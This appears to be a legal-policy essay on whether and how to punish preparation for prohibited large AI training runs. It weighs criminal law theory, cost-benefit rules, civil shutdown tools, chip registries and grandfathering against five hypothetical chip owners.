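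Critics of punishing early worry that governments rarely limit it to the cases that justify it. Zedner and Ashworth (2019) describe states turning to new preventive crimes, policing and punishment as public demands for protection grow, with serious harm to civil liberties. Spain appears to be one example. In *Is prevention better than cure?*, Alonso Rimo (2021) argues that the country's expanding crimes of preparation punish people largely for being dangerous rather than for the harm they caused.

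### People who can still turn back

Alexander and Ferzan argue in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes* (2011) that a person who has only taken steps toward a crime is not yet culpable and does not deserve punishment. That person can still decide against it. Intentions about the future also depend on conditions and can waver, and circumstances may change so that the act would no longer be wrong. On their account, a would-be killer aiming a gun at a rival has not attempted murder until he squeezes the trigger, because that is when he first sets off events he believes he can't control.

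This test gives an odd result for AI training. An engineer can usually stop a run with one command, so a developer who launched a forbidden run might not be culpable of an attempt even when the run was 99% of the way to the limit. Alexander and Ferzan would allow a separate charge for creating a risk, which could apply if the half-trained system was already dangerous. That charge would be harder to bring if only the finished model posed a danger.

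In *Criminal Attempts* (1996), R. A. Duff does not insist on the last act, but he shares some of the concern. He argues that a state that regards its citizens as responsible should be slow to coerce them for wrongs they will probably commit, since this treats them as if they could not respond to reasons for stopping. Duff considers this a requirement in its own right, one that preventing harm does not outweigh. He would presumably object to convicting a founder at the purchasing stage even if 9 out of 10 such founders went on to launch.

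The best reply is in *Attempts and Renunciations*, which proposes a "buffer zone" around serious crimes. The state could charge anyone who enters the zone, but a person who stopped voluntarily could escape punishment by proving it. The law would still treat people as capable of stopping, and the zone could be wider for graver harms. The essay acknowledges that some people who would have stopped won't be able to convince a court, and accepts this as a moral drawback.

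This reply supports arresting a developer who has configured a forbidden run and cleared the cluster for it, but it gives much weaker support for punishing a purchase of chips. The people in the essay's examples are lying in the weeds outside a rival's house or climbing the steps of a bank, while a founder who orders chips is closer to someone buying a rifle. The reply also depends on a defense for people who abandon their plans, which most US federal courts don't allow in attempt cases.

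Alexander and Ferzan suggest that the state could restrict dangerous people's liberty without claiming that they deserve punishment. *Attempts and Renunciations* objects that locking up such a person would look very much like prison and might never end if the person refused to give up the plan. The objection is weaker for AI training, because officials can restrict the chips without detaining their owner.

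### Possession and the power of the police

In *Policing Possession* (2001), the criminal law scholar Markus Dubber argues that possession offenses have replaced the old vagrancy laws as a way for police and prosecutors to remove people whom the state considers dangerous. Possession is easy to detect, since any search may turn something up, and easy to prove, since prosecutors often need little or no evidence of a guilty mind.

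His figures come from New York State, where police made 106,565 arrests for possession in 1998, about 18% of all arrests. Judges and juries reached verdicts in only 295 of those cases, and 129 of the verdicts were acquittals. Of the people arrested, 33,219 went to prison or jail, nearly all of them without a trial. The defendants who went to trial may have had unusually good defenses, so their 44% acquittal rate can't be applied to the rest. But it suggests that some people who pleaded guilty might have been acquitted at trial.

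Dubber also describes a New York man whom a court acquitted of several burglaries but convicted of possessing the stolen goods. The judge called him a "scourge to the community" and sentenced him to 25 years to life. Similarly, a prosecutor who could not prove that someone planned a training run might charge them with exceeding a chip cap instead.

A defender of the cap would answer that police cannot find a thousand H100s by searching pedestrians, and that companies with clusters that large can afford lawyers. This answer is fair if the threshold is high, but at 16 chips the owner might be a student club or a three-person startup. Startup founders facing ten years in prison if convicted at trial, or six months if they plead guilty, might plead guilty even if they had a good explanation for the chips.

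The offenses could also discourage political debate. *Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* argues that representative democracy requires citizens to be politically independent of their government, and that offenses meant to pre-empt harm undermine this independence. If prosecutors could use a chip owner's public criticism of the training limit as evidence of a plan to break it, other owners would have a reason to keep quiet. A legislature could reduce this problem by specifying that opposition to the law is not evidence of intent to violate it.

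### Shavell on deterrence and timing

The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell argues on deterrence grounds, in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990), that punishing attempts is a relatively inexpensive way to raise the chance that a wrongdoer faces any punishment at all. Suppose investigators catch 20% of developers who complete a forbidden run, and the sentence is ten years. A developer considering a run then faces two years in prison on average. If investigators can also catch 30% of developers before they finish, the overall chance of punishment rises to 44% (30% plus a fifth of the remaining 70%), and the average rises to 4.4 years without Congress having to lengthen the sentence.

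Early punishment might be the only kind that could deter anyone from risking the worst catastrophes, since courts may not exist afterward. But Shavell ties the penalty to how much harm the attempt could have done and how likely it was to do it. A company that has only bought chips is less likely to cause harm than one that has started a training run, so on this theory it should usually receive a lighter penalty.

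In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, Shavell (1993) asked more generally when the law should step in. He developed his answer in a book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), which distinguishes preventing an act, penalizing it once it happens, and penalizing it only if it causes harm. The choice depends mainly on what the state knows, whether penalties deter, and how much enforcement costs.

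If the state can't tell which people carrying guns will threaten somebody, it may do better to punish those who draw their guns than to stop everyone from carrying one. Early intervention is more attractive when the state knows more than the person does, for example that an insecticide causes cancer. In AI training, a government with its own testing program could understand the danger of large runs better than a small developer does, but only the developer knows whether it is planning one.

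Penalties based on harm can fail to deter when the harm could exceed everything the wrongdoer owns. Suppose a run would earn a company $5 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If the company pays only when damage occurs, it will be deterred only if it has at least $500 billion to lose, because 1% of $500 billion is $5 billion. A certain fine of $10 billion for starting the run, equal to the expected damage, would deter the company even if it had only $5 billion. This example, which is Shavell's with larger numbers, supports punishing a company for starting the run. It would support punishing a company for buying the chips only if officials could tell which purchases were leading to a run.

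Shavell expects regulators to do best with things they can easily judge and check. They can require a hotel to install sprinklers, but they would find it harder to decide how much wood it should keep in the basement. For a cluster, the equivalent of a sprinkler might be a registered location or a meter that records how the chips are used. The owner's long-term plans, like the right amount of wood, are harder to judge. Shavell calls much of his discussion "frankly conjectural" and leaves out some considerations, such as how the law distributes income.

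### A rule for choosing the stage

Mungan (2018), in *Mere Preparation*, suggests separating preparation from attempt by comparing the cost of mistakes with the benefit of deterrence, instead of measuring how near the defendant came to the crime. A simple version of this idea is to act against an owner at a given stage if

p × H > (1 − p) × C + E

Here p is the probability that the owner is guilty, and H is the harm that acting now would prevent if the owner is guilty. H should already allow for the chance that the run would have failed or proved harmless, or that officials could have stopped it later. C is the loss to an owner who turns out to be innocent, and E is the cost of enforcement.

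The probabilities in the next table come from the earlier invented example, in which 2 of 2,000 owners plan a forbidden run, and the costs are also invented. An inspection costs an innocent owner $100,000 and the government $50,000. Shutting down 1,000 H100s for a month costs the owner $2 million, roughly what the chips might earn in rent, and the government $200,000. Prosecuting and imprisoning an innocent owner costs that owner $50 million and the government $5 million. Each entry shows how large H must be for the measure to pass the test.

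| Warning signs | Probability of guilt | Inspection | One-month shutdown | Prosecution and prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 0.1% | $150 million | $2.2 billion | $55 billion |
| One | about 2% | $8 million | $120 million | $3 billion |
| Two | about 24% | $500,000 | $7 million | $175 million |
| Three | about 85% | $80,000 | $600,000 | $14 million |

If a typical forbidden run would cause $20 million of expected harm, one warning sign would justify only an inspection. Two would justify an inspection or a shutdown, but not prison. The rule therefore tends to justify mild measures early and severe ones late, without any special theory of attempt.

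The results depend on whether the three signs are independent. If they are not, the probability of guilt is only 5% to 6%, and prosecution passes only if it averts about $950 million of harm, rather than $14 million.

The rule also permits convictions that a court should refuse. With three independent signs and $20 million at stake, it allows prison even though a 15% chance that the defendant is innocent leaves a reasonable doubt.

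### When the assumed harm is enormous

American regulators typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion. If a forbidden run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, stopping it would be worth $80 billion. That is more than the $55 billion in the top row of the table, so the rule would justify imprisoning an owner without any evidence against them.

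It would also justify imprisoning all 2,000 owners. Stopping the two planned runs would avert $160 billion of expected harm, while the 1,998 innocent owners would lose about $100 billion and the government would spend $10 billion. If the guess about the danger were slightly higher, the same reasoning would justify imprisoning people who had only asked for a price.

An economist might reply that the government should try cheaper measures first, but this reply depends on the assumed chance of extinction being low enough. Inspecting all 2,000 owners would cost about $300 million. If inspections stopped 95% of forbidden runs, only $8 billion of the $160 billion in expected harm would remain, far too little to justify mass imprisonment. But if the assumed chance of extinction were raised to one in 10,000, the expected harm remaining after inspections would be about $800 billion, and the rule would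 again justify prison.

Anyone can also use very small probabilities to argue for the opposite policy. Imprisoning chip owners might have a one-in-a-million chance of provoking a war, or of stopping the research that would have made AI safe. Nobody can measure such chances, and the officials who estimate them may also want the power to make arrests.

Husak objects to the cost-benefit calculation itself, because he thinks a liberal state gives rights more weight than such a calculation does. On this view, an innocent chip owner's right not to be imprisoned limits what the government may do, even when the benefits of imprisonment outweigh the costs. Von Hirsch would add that the size of a possible catastrophe does not make someone who never chose to cause it blameworthy.

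Some philosophers reply that even strong rights can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. Perhaps they can, and a government facing an imminent catastrophe might be justified in detaining an innocent person. But it would then owe that person an apology and compensation. Convicting the person would mean declaring that they did something wrong, which would be false however great the danger.

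### Stopping a run without convicting anyone

Most reasons for acting early are reasons to stop the training run, and governments can often do that through civil or administrative measures, without a criminal trial. These measures are easier to reverse than a conviction if officials are wrong about the chips' owner.

Inspection can come before punishment. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a case about housing inspections in San Francisco, the U.S. Supreme Court held that inspectors normally need a warrant but can obtain one under reasonable general standards, such as the age of the buildings in an area, without evidence against a particular owner. A statute could similarly provide for yearly inspections of every chip cluster above a certain size, even if only 0.1% of owners were planning a crime.

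An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a person who disobeys can face fines or jail for contempt. To obtain a preliminary injunction in federal court, a party usually must show that it will probably win the case, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor the order. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side. Shavell considers injunctions especially useful against firms that could cause great harm but have few assets. They are less useful if nobody discovers the run until a few hours before it ends.

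Export law has a faster tool than prosecution, the temporary denial order. The Commerce Department can issue one when necessary to prevent an imminent violation, and it bars a company from dealing in controlled American goods for up to 180 days. The department doesn't need a conviction or a prior hearing, and it can renew the order. A regulator of AI training could have a similar power to order a cloud company to suspend one customer's job, or to seal the network links that join a cluster.

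Cutting off a data center's electricity is a cruder method because all its customers lose service, which may include hospitals and banks as well as the suspected developer. Suspending a single cloud account does less damage, but the cloud company must be able to tell which machines are working on the forbidden run. Seizing the chips is the most reliable way to stop a run on that hardware, and losing such expensive equipment gives the owner a strong reason not to try again.

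These measures have their own dangers, because officials may use them precisely to avoid the safeguards of a criminal trial. Chalmers (2015), reviewing *Preventive Justice*, observes that criminal law theory has trouble accommodating the state's efforts to prevent crime, which sometimes rely on civil process. In England, for example, the High Court can use a serious crime prevention order to impose restrictions on someone it finds to have been involved in serious crime, which can include conduct likely to facilitate an offense that nobody committed. Breaching the order can lead to five years in prison.

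A shutdown power would be fairer if it expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it, and if the owner could see the evidence and reply. The government could also compensate owners who turned out to be innocent, which in the invented example would mean paying $2 million for a month without 1,000 H100s. This would shift the cost to the budget of the agency that made the mistake, giving its officials a reason to be careful.

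Penalties would still be useful. If the government only stopped training runs, a rich developer could keep trying in the hope that one would escape notice. Punishing an owner who defies a clear order to stop raises few of the objections to punishing preparation, because the owner has been specifically warned.

### What early rules have cost lawful users

The rule accounts for the harm to innocent owners who are investigated, but a strict law can also deter people from buying chips at all. Nobody seems to have measured how the proposals for a training ban have affected chip buyers or researchers. Export controls provide some evidence, although they mostly concern where chips go.

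In April 2025, the American government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia, which had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits, took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it no longer expected to sell. The government reversed its policy a few months later. The charge measures a lawful seller's loss from a sudden change in the rules, but not how many buyers wanted the chips for harmless purposes.

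Licensing can also delay buyers whom the government would eventually approve. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export license applications, for many kinds of goods, were stuck at the Commerce Department. At the rental value in the invented example, a three-month wait for 1,000 H100s would cost a lawful buyer about $6 million, three times the cost of a mistaken one-month shutdown.

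The American rules on dangerous pathogens offer better evidence about the effects on researchers. Congress tightened them in 2001 and 2002, partly through the possession offense in section 175(b). Dias and colleagues (2010) examined publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus and found that American research had not declined overall. But the number of papers per million dollars of funding dropped sharply, which they interpreted as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of the work. Funding also grew rapidly after the 2001 anthrax attacks, so the new rules may account for only part of the change.

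Fear of prosecution can affect people who have not been accused of anything. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics, often over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research. The survey cannot separate the effect of the prosecutions from the effect of wider hostility toward China, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond.

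## Possible offenses tested on five cases

The risk that early punishment poses to lawful chip owners depends on how the legislature words the offense. The six model offenses below are illustrations for comparison. They assume a national statute that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires anyone who keeps more than 16 H100-equivalents to register them.

1. Attempt: taking a substantial step toward a prohibited training run, with the intent to carry it out.
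2. Conspiracy: agreeing with at least one other person to carry out a prohibited run, if any of them then does something to advance the plan.
3. Preparation: doing anything to prepare for a prohibited run after firmly deciding to carry it out.
4. Unjustified possession: knowingly possessing more AI chips than a lawful purpose reasonably justifies.
5. Failure to register: owning more than 16 H100-equivalents, knowing that the law requires registration, and missing the deadline.
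6. Prohibited construction: knowingly building or upgrading an AI data center during a moratorium.

The construction offense adapts S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in March. The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress expressly ends the moratorium and passes laws on several subjects, including federal review of AI products before release. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single server rack.

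S. 4214 contains no criminal penalties, though the Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and withhold future permits. The bill does not cover chips that people already own. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, and smugglers could probably go to prison under existing export law. The model offense goes further by making the construction itself a crime.

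### Five owners and their plans

A cloud company has 50,000 registered H100s, of which 15,000 are idle because some customers left and some servers are still in crates. If the company installed and connected all the idle chips, they alone could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two days at 40% utilization, but nobody at the company plans to do that.

Three founders of a startup have 2,000 undeclared H100s and no customers. They have approved a written plan for a run of 10^25 FLOP and have finished their small test runs. The full run would take nearly five months and would pass the legal limit after about two weeks.

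A firm bought 5,000 H100s after the ban took effect, registered them and left them in crates. In one version, its directors will train a large model only if the legislature repeals the ban. In the other, they have decided to start a forbidden training run as soon as a rival does.

A landlord leases a building to an AI company at a fixed rent. After overhearing some engineers, he suspects his tenant plans a forbidden run, but he has seen no documents and does not want to help.

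A university group owns 24 H100s in three servers, which it bought before the 16-chip limit took effect. It trains small models of proteins and has never heard of the limit. Its chips would need more than three years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The table predicts whether a court could properly convict on these facts.

| Offense | Cloud company | Startup | Firm with crated chips | Landlord | University group |
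|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | No, it has no plan | Probably yes, given the plan, the working cluster and the tests | No, it is too far from a run | No, he does not intend the run | No, it has no plan |
| Conspiracy | No | Yes, the founders agreed and then acted | Not if it is waiting for repeal; probably yes if it will follow a rival | No, he has agreed only to a lease | No |
| Preparation | No | Yes | Not if it is waiting for repeal; probably yes if it will follow a rival | No | No |
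| Unjustified possession | Uncertain, because of the idle chips | Yes, it has no lawful use for them | Uncertain if it is waiting for repeal; yes if it will follow a rival | No, he has no chips | No, its research uses all 24 |
| Failure to register | No | Yes, if the founders knew of the duty | No, it registered | No | Not until it learns of the duty |
| Prohibited construction | Yes, if it installs the crated servers | Only if it built or upgraded a large enough site during the moratorium | Not until it starts building | Yes, if he refits the building as a large AI site | No, three servers are too few |

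### The mistakes each offense would produce

Attempt gives the most reliable convictions, because the startup has done nearly everything except launch. But the police might have had only days to arrest the founders, between the last test and the start of the run. Attempt also does not cover the firm that has decided to follow a rival, although that firm could be dangerous once it installs its chips.

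Conspiracy covers that firm and would have covered the startup's three founders months earlier. It would not cover a lone founder who did the same work with AI agents, but a junior engineer who joined the three founders for a week could be guilty of it.

The preparation offense would solve the problem of the lone founder, and it produces no plainly wrong result on the stated facts. In a real case, though, the jury would have to infer from the firm's files what its directors had decided. If the board minutes were vague, a jury could easily convict directors who had decided nothing, or acquit directors who had kept them vague on purpose.

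A law against unjustified possession would threaten the wrong company. The cloud company's 15,000 idle chips may reflect a bad quarter, but a prosecutor could ask why it needs them, and its lawyers would have to defend a sales forecast that turned out wrong. The startup could protect itself by renting half of its chips to real customers and claiming that it had expected more of them. It is also unclear whether the offense would cover a firm that is waiting for repeal. Its purpose is lawful, but a jury might not accept the hope of repeal as a reason to hold 5,000 chips when nobody has proposed repealing the law.

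Failure to register is easy to prove against the startup and doesn't apply to the cloud company. But the offense misses anyone who registers while planning a crime. The firm that will follow a rival has committed no registration offense, and neither would the startup if it had declared its 2,000 chips and kept quiet about its plan. Inspectors would at least know from the register where to look.

The construction ban performs worst on these five cases. The cloud company could break it by unpacking servers it already owns, since the U.S. Senate bill does not define "upgrading" either. The startup could carry out its whole plan without breaking it if the cluster was finished before the moratorium began. Even a new cluster of 2,000 H100s would draw only 2 or 3 megawatts, so a prosecutor would have to show that the startup was developing models "at scale". The ban is a poor way to identify who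 is planning a large run, but it is a reasonable tool for limiting how many are possible because, unlike the other offenses, it could slow the growth of computing power.

None of the offenses except the construction ban covers the landlord, which seems right while he only suspects. A legislature that wanted information from people like him could require them to report specific facts, such as a tenant's request to bypass an electricity meter. He could then be fined for not reporting the request, without anyone having to decide what he suspected about the tenant.

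### Piling one early offense on another

If a legislature creates a preparatory or possession offense without saying more, prosecutors may be able to charge people with attempting or conspiring to commit that offense too.

This matters little for the preparation offense, which already covers "anything" a determined person does, but it matters a great deal for unjustified possession. If two managers at the cloud company agree to order 20,000 more chips and one of them emails a supplier, a prosecutor could charge them with conspiring to possess too many chips, even if the supplier had none to sell and the managers canceled the order the next day. The crime would be agreeing to a purchase that a jury later considered excessive.

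In *R v Déry* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to allow this kind of layering. Police monitoring telephone calls in another investigation heard Jacques Déry and Daniel Savard discuss stealing liquor stored outdoors. The trial judge found that they had never reached an agreement and so had not conspired, but convicted them of attempting to conspire. The Supreme Court unanimously acquitted them because the criminal law should not apply to people who had only talked about committing a crime. England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 also rules out attempts to conspire. It does not generally rule out attempts to commit preparatory offenses, so a British chip law would need its own clause to exclude them.

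Prosecutors can also win several convictions for a single plan. The Model Penal Code allows only one conviction among attempt, solicitation and conspiracy when they target the same crime, but under *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), federal courts generally treat two offenses as separate if each requires proof of a fact that the other does not. Conspiracy requires an agreement and attempt requires a substantial step, so the startup's founders could receive a sentence for each. Preparation would probably merge into attempt, because proving a substantial step and a firm intent also proves preparation.

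Suppose the maximum sentences were 1 year for failure to register, 2 for preparation, 3 for conspiracy, 5 for attempt and 10 for a completed run. Even if preparation merged into attempt, a judge could impose the other three maximums consecutively and imprison the founders for 9 years, nearly as long as the maximum for a completed run. A short clause could prevent this by forbidding charges of attempting or conspiring to commit the preparation, possession or registration offenses, and by allowing only one conviction among attempt, conspiracy and preparation for the same planned run. The founders could also be convicted of the registration offense, because hiding chips from inspectors is a separate wrong. Anyone who knowingly helped the startup hide its chips could still be guilty as an accessory to the completed registration offense.

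### Lower penalties for earlier stages

The graduated sentences in that example differ from much American law. The Model Penal Code generally grades attempt and conspiracy as seriously as the intended crime, and lowers the grade only when that crime is among the most serious felonies. Its drafters were thinking mostly of people who had come fairly close to robbery or murder, whereas an offense that begins with an email about chips covers people much further from completing the crime.

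Lower early penalties also give people a reason to stop. If preparation and the completed run both carried a maximum of 10 years, founders who had bought chips would add little to their potential sentence by launching the run. If the maximum for preparation were 2 years, launching would add up to 8 more. The lower sentence would deter fewer people from buying chips, so a legislature would have to rely more on inspections at that stage.

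### People who already own the chips

The university group bought its servers lawfully, and the U.S. Constitution forbids punishing it for that purchase under a later law. The Constitution probably does allow punishment for keeping the chips after the law changes. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had lawfully bought for his own use before the state banned its possession. The Court reasoned that the law applied only to his continued possession, so it did not punish him retroactively.

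A legislature can avoid most of the unfairness with a grace period. Scher and colleagues set a 120-day deadline in their treaty text, but their appendix describes a slower rollout that starts with the biggest sites:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | When authorities should have it under monitoring |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
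| More than 16 | Within about two years |

The two schedules conflict for the university group, which would have about four months under the treaty text and about two years under the appendix. Both schedules bind governments rather than owners, so the national statute would have to set a definite date for the group. The slower schedule fits the danger better, because the university would need years to complete a forbidden run that the cloud company could complete within hours. But it gives dishonest owners of small clusters more time to hide them, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

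The group could keep ownership under the plan. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger monitored data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidize the electricity. It is less clear whether the group could sell one server and keep 16 chips, which the cap allows. The draft forbids governments to break up or reassign a cluster to bring it below the cap, and the sale would need advance approval. Selling surplus chips is the most obvious solution but might look like evasion, so a criminal statute should state plainly that a sale to a registered buyer is a lawful way to comply.

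Other rules have treated existing owners more generously. In Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, the analyst McGuire says that American officials closed a loophole in the export rules but said companies could keep using chips they had bought through it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would combine permits with hardware monitoring. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, reports that the 2024 version had a grandfather clause for existing systems, and that its hardware permit covered a specific collection of equipment, so an owner had to apply again to add substantially to it. These terms would suit the university group, which could keep its 24 chips but would have to explain a purchase of 200 more. thezvi thinks the approach is sensible only if approval is fast and cheap when an application raises no concerns.

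A permanent exemption would be riskier if it covered large owners. If the cloud company could keep 50,000 chips outside the system because it bought them early, buyers would rush to stockpile before the law took effect, and the law would not cover the clusters most useful for breaking it.

### Safe harbors and lawful purposes

A safe harbor protects people from prosecution if they meet stated conditions. For chips, it might cover any owner who has registered a stock, declared what it is for and admitted inspectors, so that the owner cannot be guilty of unjustified possession. The cloud company would then only have to show that it had declared its idle chips and that they were idle, instead of convincing a jury that it needed them.

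Inspectors can check the second point quite easily if the chips are out of their servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking equipment to operate, so chips stacked on a table are evidently not running. The firm with 5,000 crated chips could therefore have a safe harbor as long as the crates stayed sealed and inspectors could count them. Its directors might still intend to follow a rival, but they would have to break the seals first, which would warn the authorities.

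Chips in use are harder to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simple registry in which a data center's operator records each job's size, the model involved and whether the job is training or inference. A dishonest operator could record one run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP as ten runs of 5 × 10^23, each below the limit. More detailed records would include saved copies of the model and everything an inspector needs to repeat the training, but lawful developers would then have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to accept simple records from most owners and require detailed ones for the largest jobs. The safe harbor should never protect someone who lied in the declaration.

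Owners outside the safe harbor would need a defense of lawful purpose, and its value depends on whether a future purpose counts. If only present use counts, the firm waiting for repeal is guilty, and so is a dealer whose stock has not sold. If any possible future use counts, the startup can claim that it was going to become a cloud company. The law could accept a future purpose when evidence from before the investigation supports it, such as a customer's inquiry or board minutes. Because the underlying conduct is so ordinary, the owner should only have to raise this evidence, and the prosecutor should then have to disprove the defense.

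### Credit for giving up the chips

If handing over undeclared chips would expose the startup's founders to prosecution, they have a reason to keep hiding the chips even after abandoning their plan. A surrender program could promise that nobody who registers or hands over chips before an investigation begins will face charges for having held them.

American gun law offers a precedent. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun, because registering the gun would have forced the owner to admit a crime. In response, Congress opened a 30-day amnesty and barred prosecutors from using registration papers against the people who filed them in cases about offenses committed before or during filing. The Court upheld the revised system in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

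A chip registry would raise this problem less often, because most owners of 17 or more chips have no crime to admit. Companies also have no privilege against self-incrimination under the US Constitution, so the startup could not refuse to register on that ground. But an individual who had missed the deadline might refuse to file late without a promise like the one Congress made. The promise should cover only the registration offense. If the founders registered their chips in March and launched the forbidden run in April, it should not protect them from prosecution for the run.

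Paying for surrendered chips would bring in more of them. Australia collected about 650,000 guns after its 1996 firearms reforms partly because it compensated the owners. Chips lose value quickly as better models appear, so a government that paid the original price would attract owners of obsolete hardware, and some people might buy old chips just to sell them to the state. Basing the payment on the market price from before the program was announced would limit this. The government could also pay less to owners who missed the registration deadline.

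The founders could surrender the chips and rent others the next day, so surrender doesn't guarantee that they have given up. Full immunity for the planned run should also require them to disclose the plan.

### What registration changes

To convict the startup's founders of failing to register, a prosecutor needs invoices or serial numbers, a missing registry entry, and evidence that the founders knew they had to register. The prosecutor would not need the written plan, and investigators could act when the chips arrived instead of waiting for the tests.

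The last element protects the university group. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), Los Angeles had convicted Virginia Lambert under an ordinance that required people with felony records to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. The Supreme Court reversed because she had no reason to know of the duty. In *Freed*, by contrast, the owner of unregistered hand grenades could be guilty without knowing this, since nobody would expect possession of grenades to be innocent. Owning 24 processors is more like living in a city than like owning grenades. But an owner who ignored an official letter with a deadline could no longer claim not to know of the duty.

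The American government has already considered registries. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, along with its location and total computing power, according to *Establishment of reporting requirements for the development of advanced artificial intelligence models*. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked the department for a registry of any large collection of advanced chips in the country. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

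The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct bill in the U.S. Congress, would have required owners of large data centers to report each site's location and owner. Anyone who failed to comply with the bill could have faced a civil fine of up to $1 million a day. Only people who knowingly deployed a model that officials had prohibited could have faced prison, for up to 10 years.

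It covered data centers capable of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s by their 16-bit speed, or just over 50,000 by their 8-bit speed, so even the cloud company might not have been covered. The startup's 2,000 chips would have been far below the threshold. A registry meant to find the startup would need a much lower one.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a high threshold of 10^26 FLOP for regulating training, partly because only a few companies could carry out such runs, so the burden would be small. It also suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. Under a registry, the seller could then check a buyer's registration before delivery, which is easier than finding the chips later. But registering chips bought secondhand or before the rule began would still depend on the owner's honesty.

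The paperwork could be inexpensive. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 owners had to update their entries every 90 days, the interval Scher and colleagues propose for governments, and each update took 10 hours at $100 an hour. Each owner would spend about $4,000 a year, and all of them together about $80 million. Other burdens could be more serious for a small laboratory. If the registry leaked, a thief or a foreign intelligence service could use it to find valuable hardware. An owner who miscounted could also face an investigation. If a legislature copied the $1 million daily fine from the 2024 bill but used a 16-chip threshold, the fine for one day could exceed the price of the university group's three servers, about $750,000.

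A registry also needs inspections to keep it accurate. The Chip Security Act, which congressional negotiators were considering for the annual defense bill in November 2026, would require ways to verify the location of exported chips. It would not register chips inside the United States, but some of its methods could help a domestic registry. An Nvidia trade group called the bill's tracking rules potentially infeasible, although Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could carry them out (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that one of the bill's options is "periodic" inspection, which would let an owner move hidden chips before the inspectors arrived. Unannounced visits would work better against the startup,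 but the university would have to accept them too.
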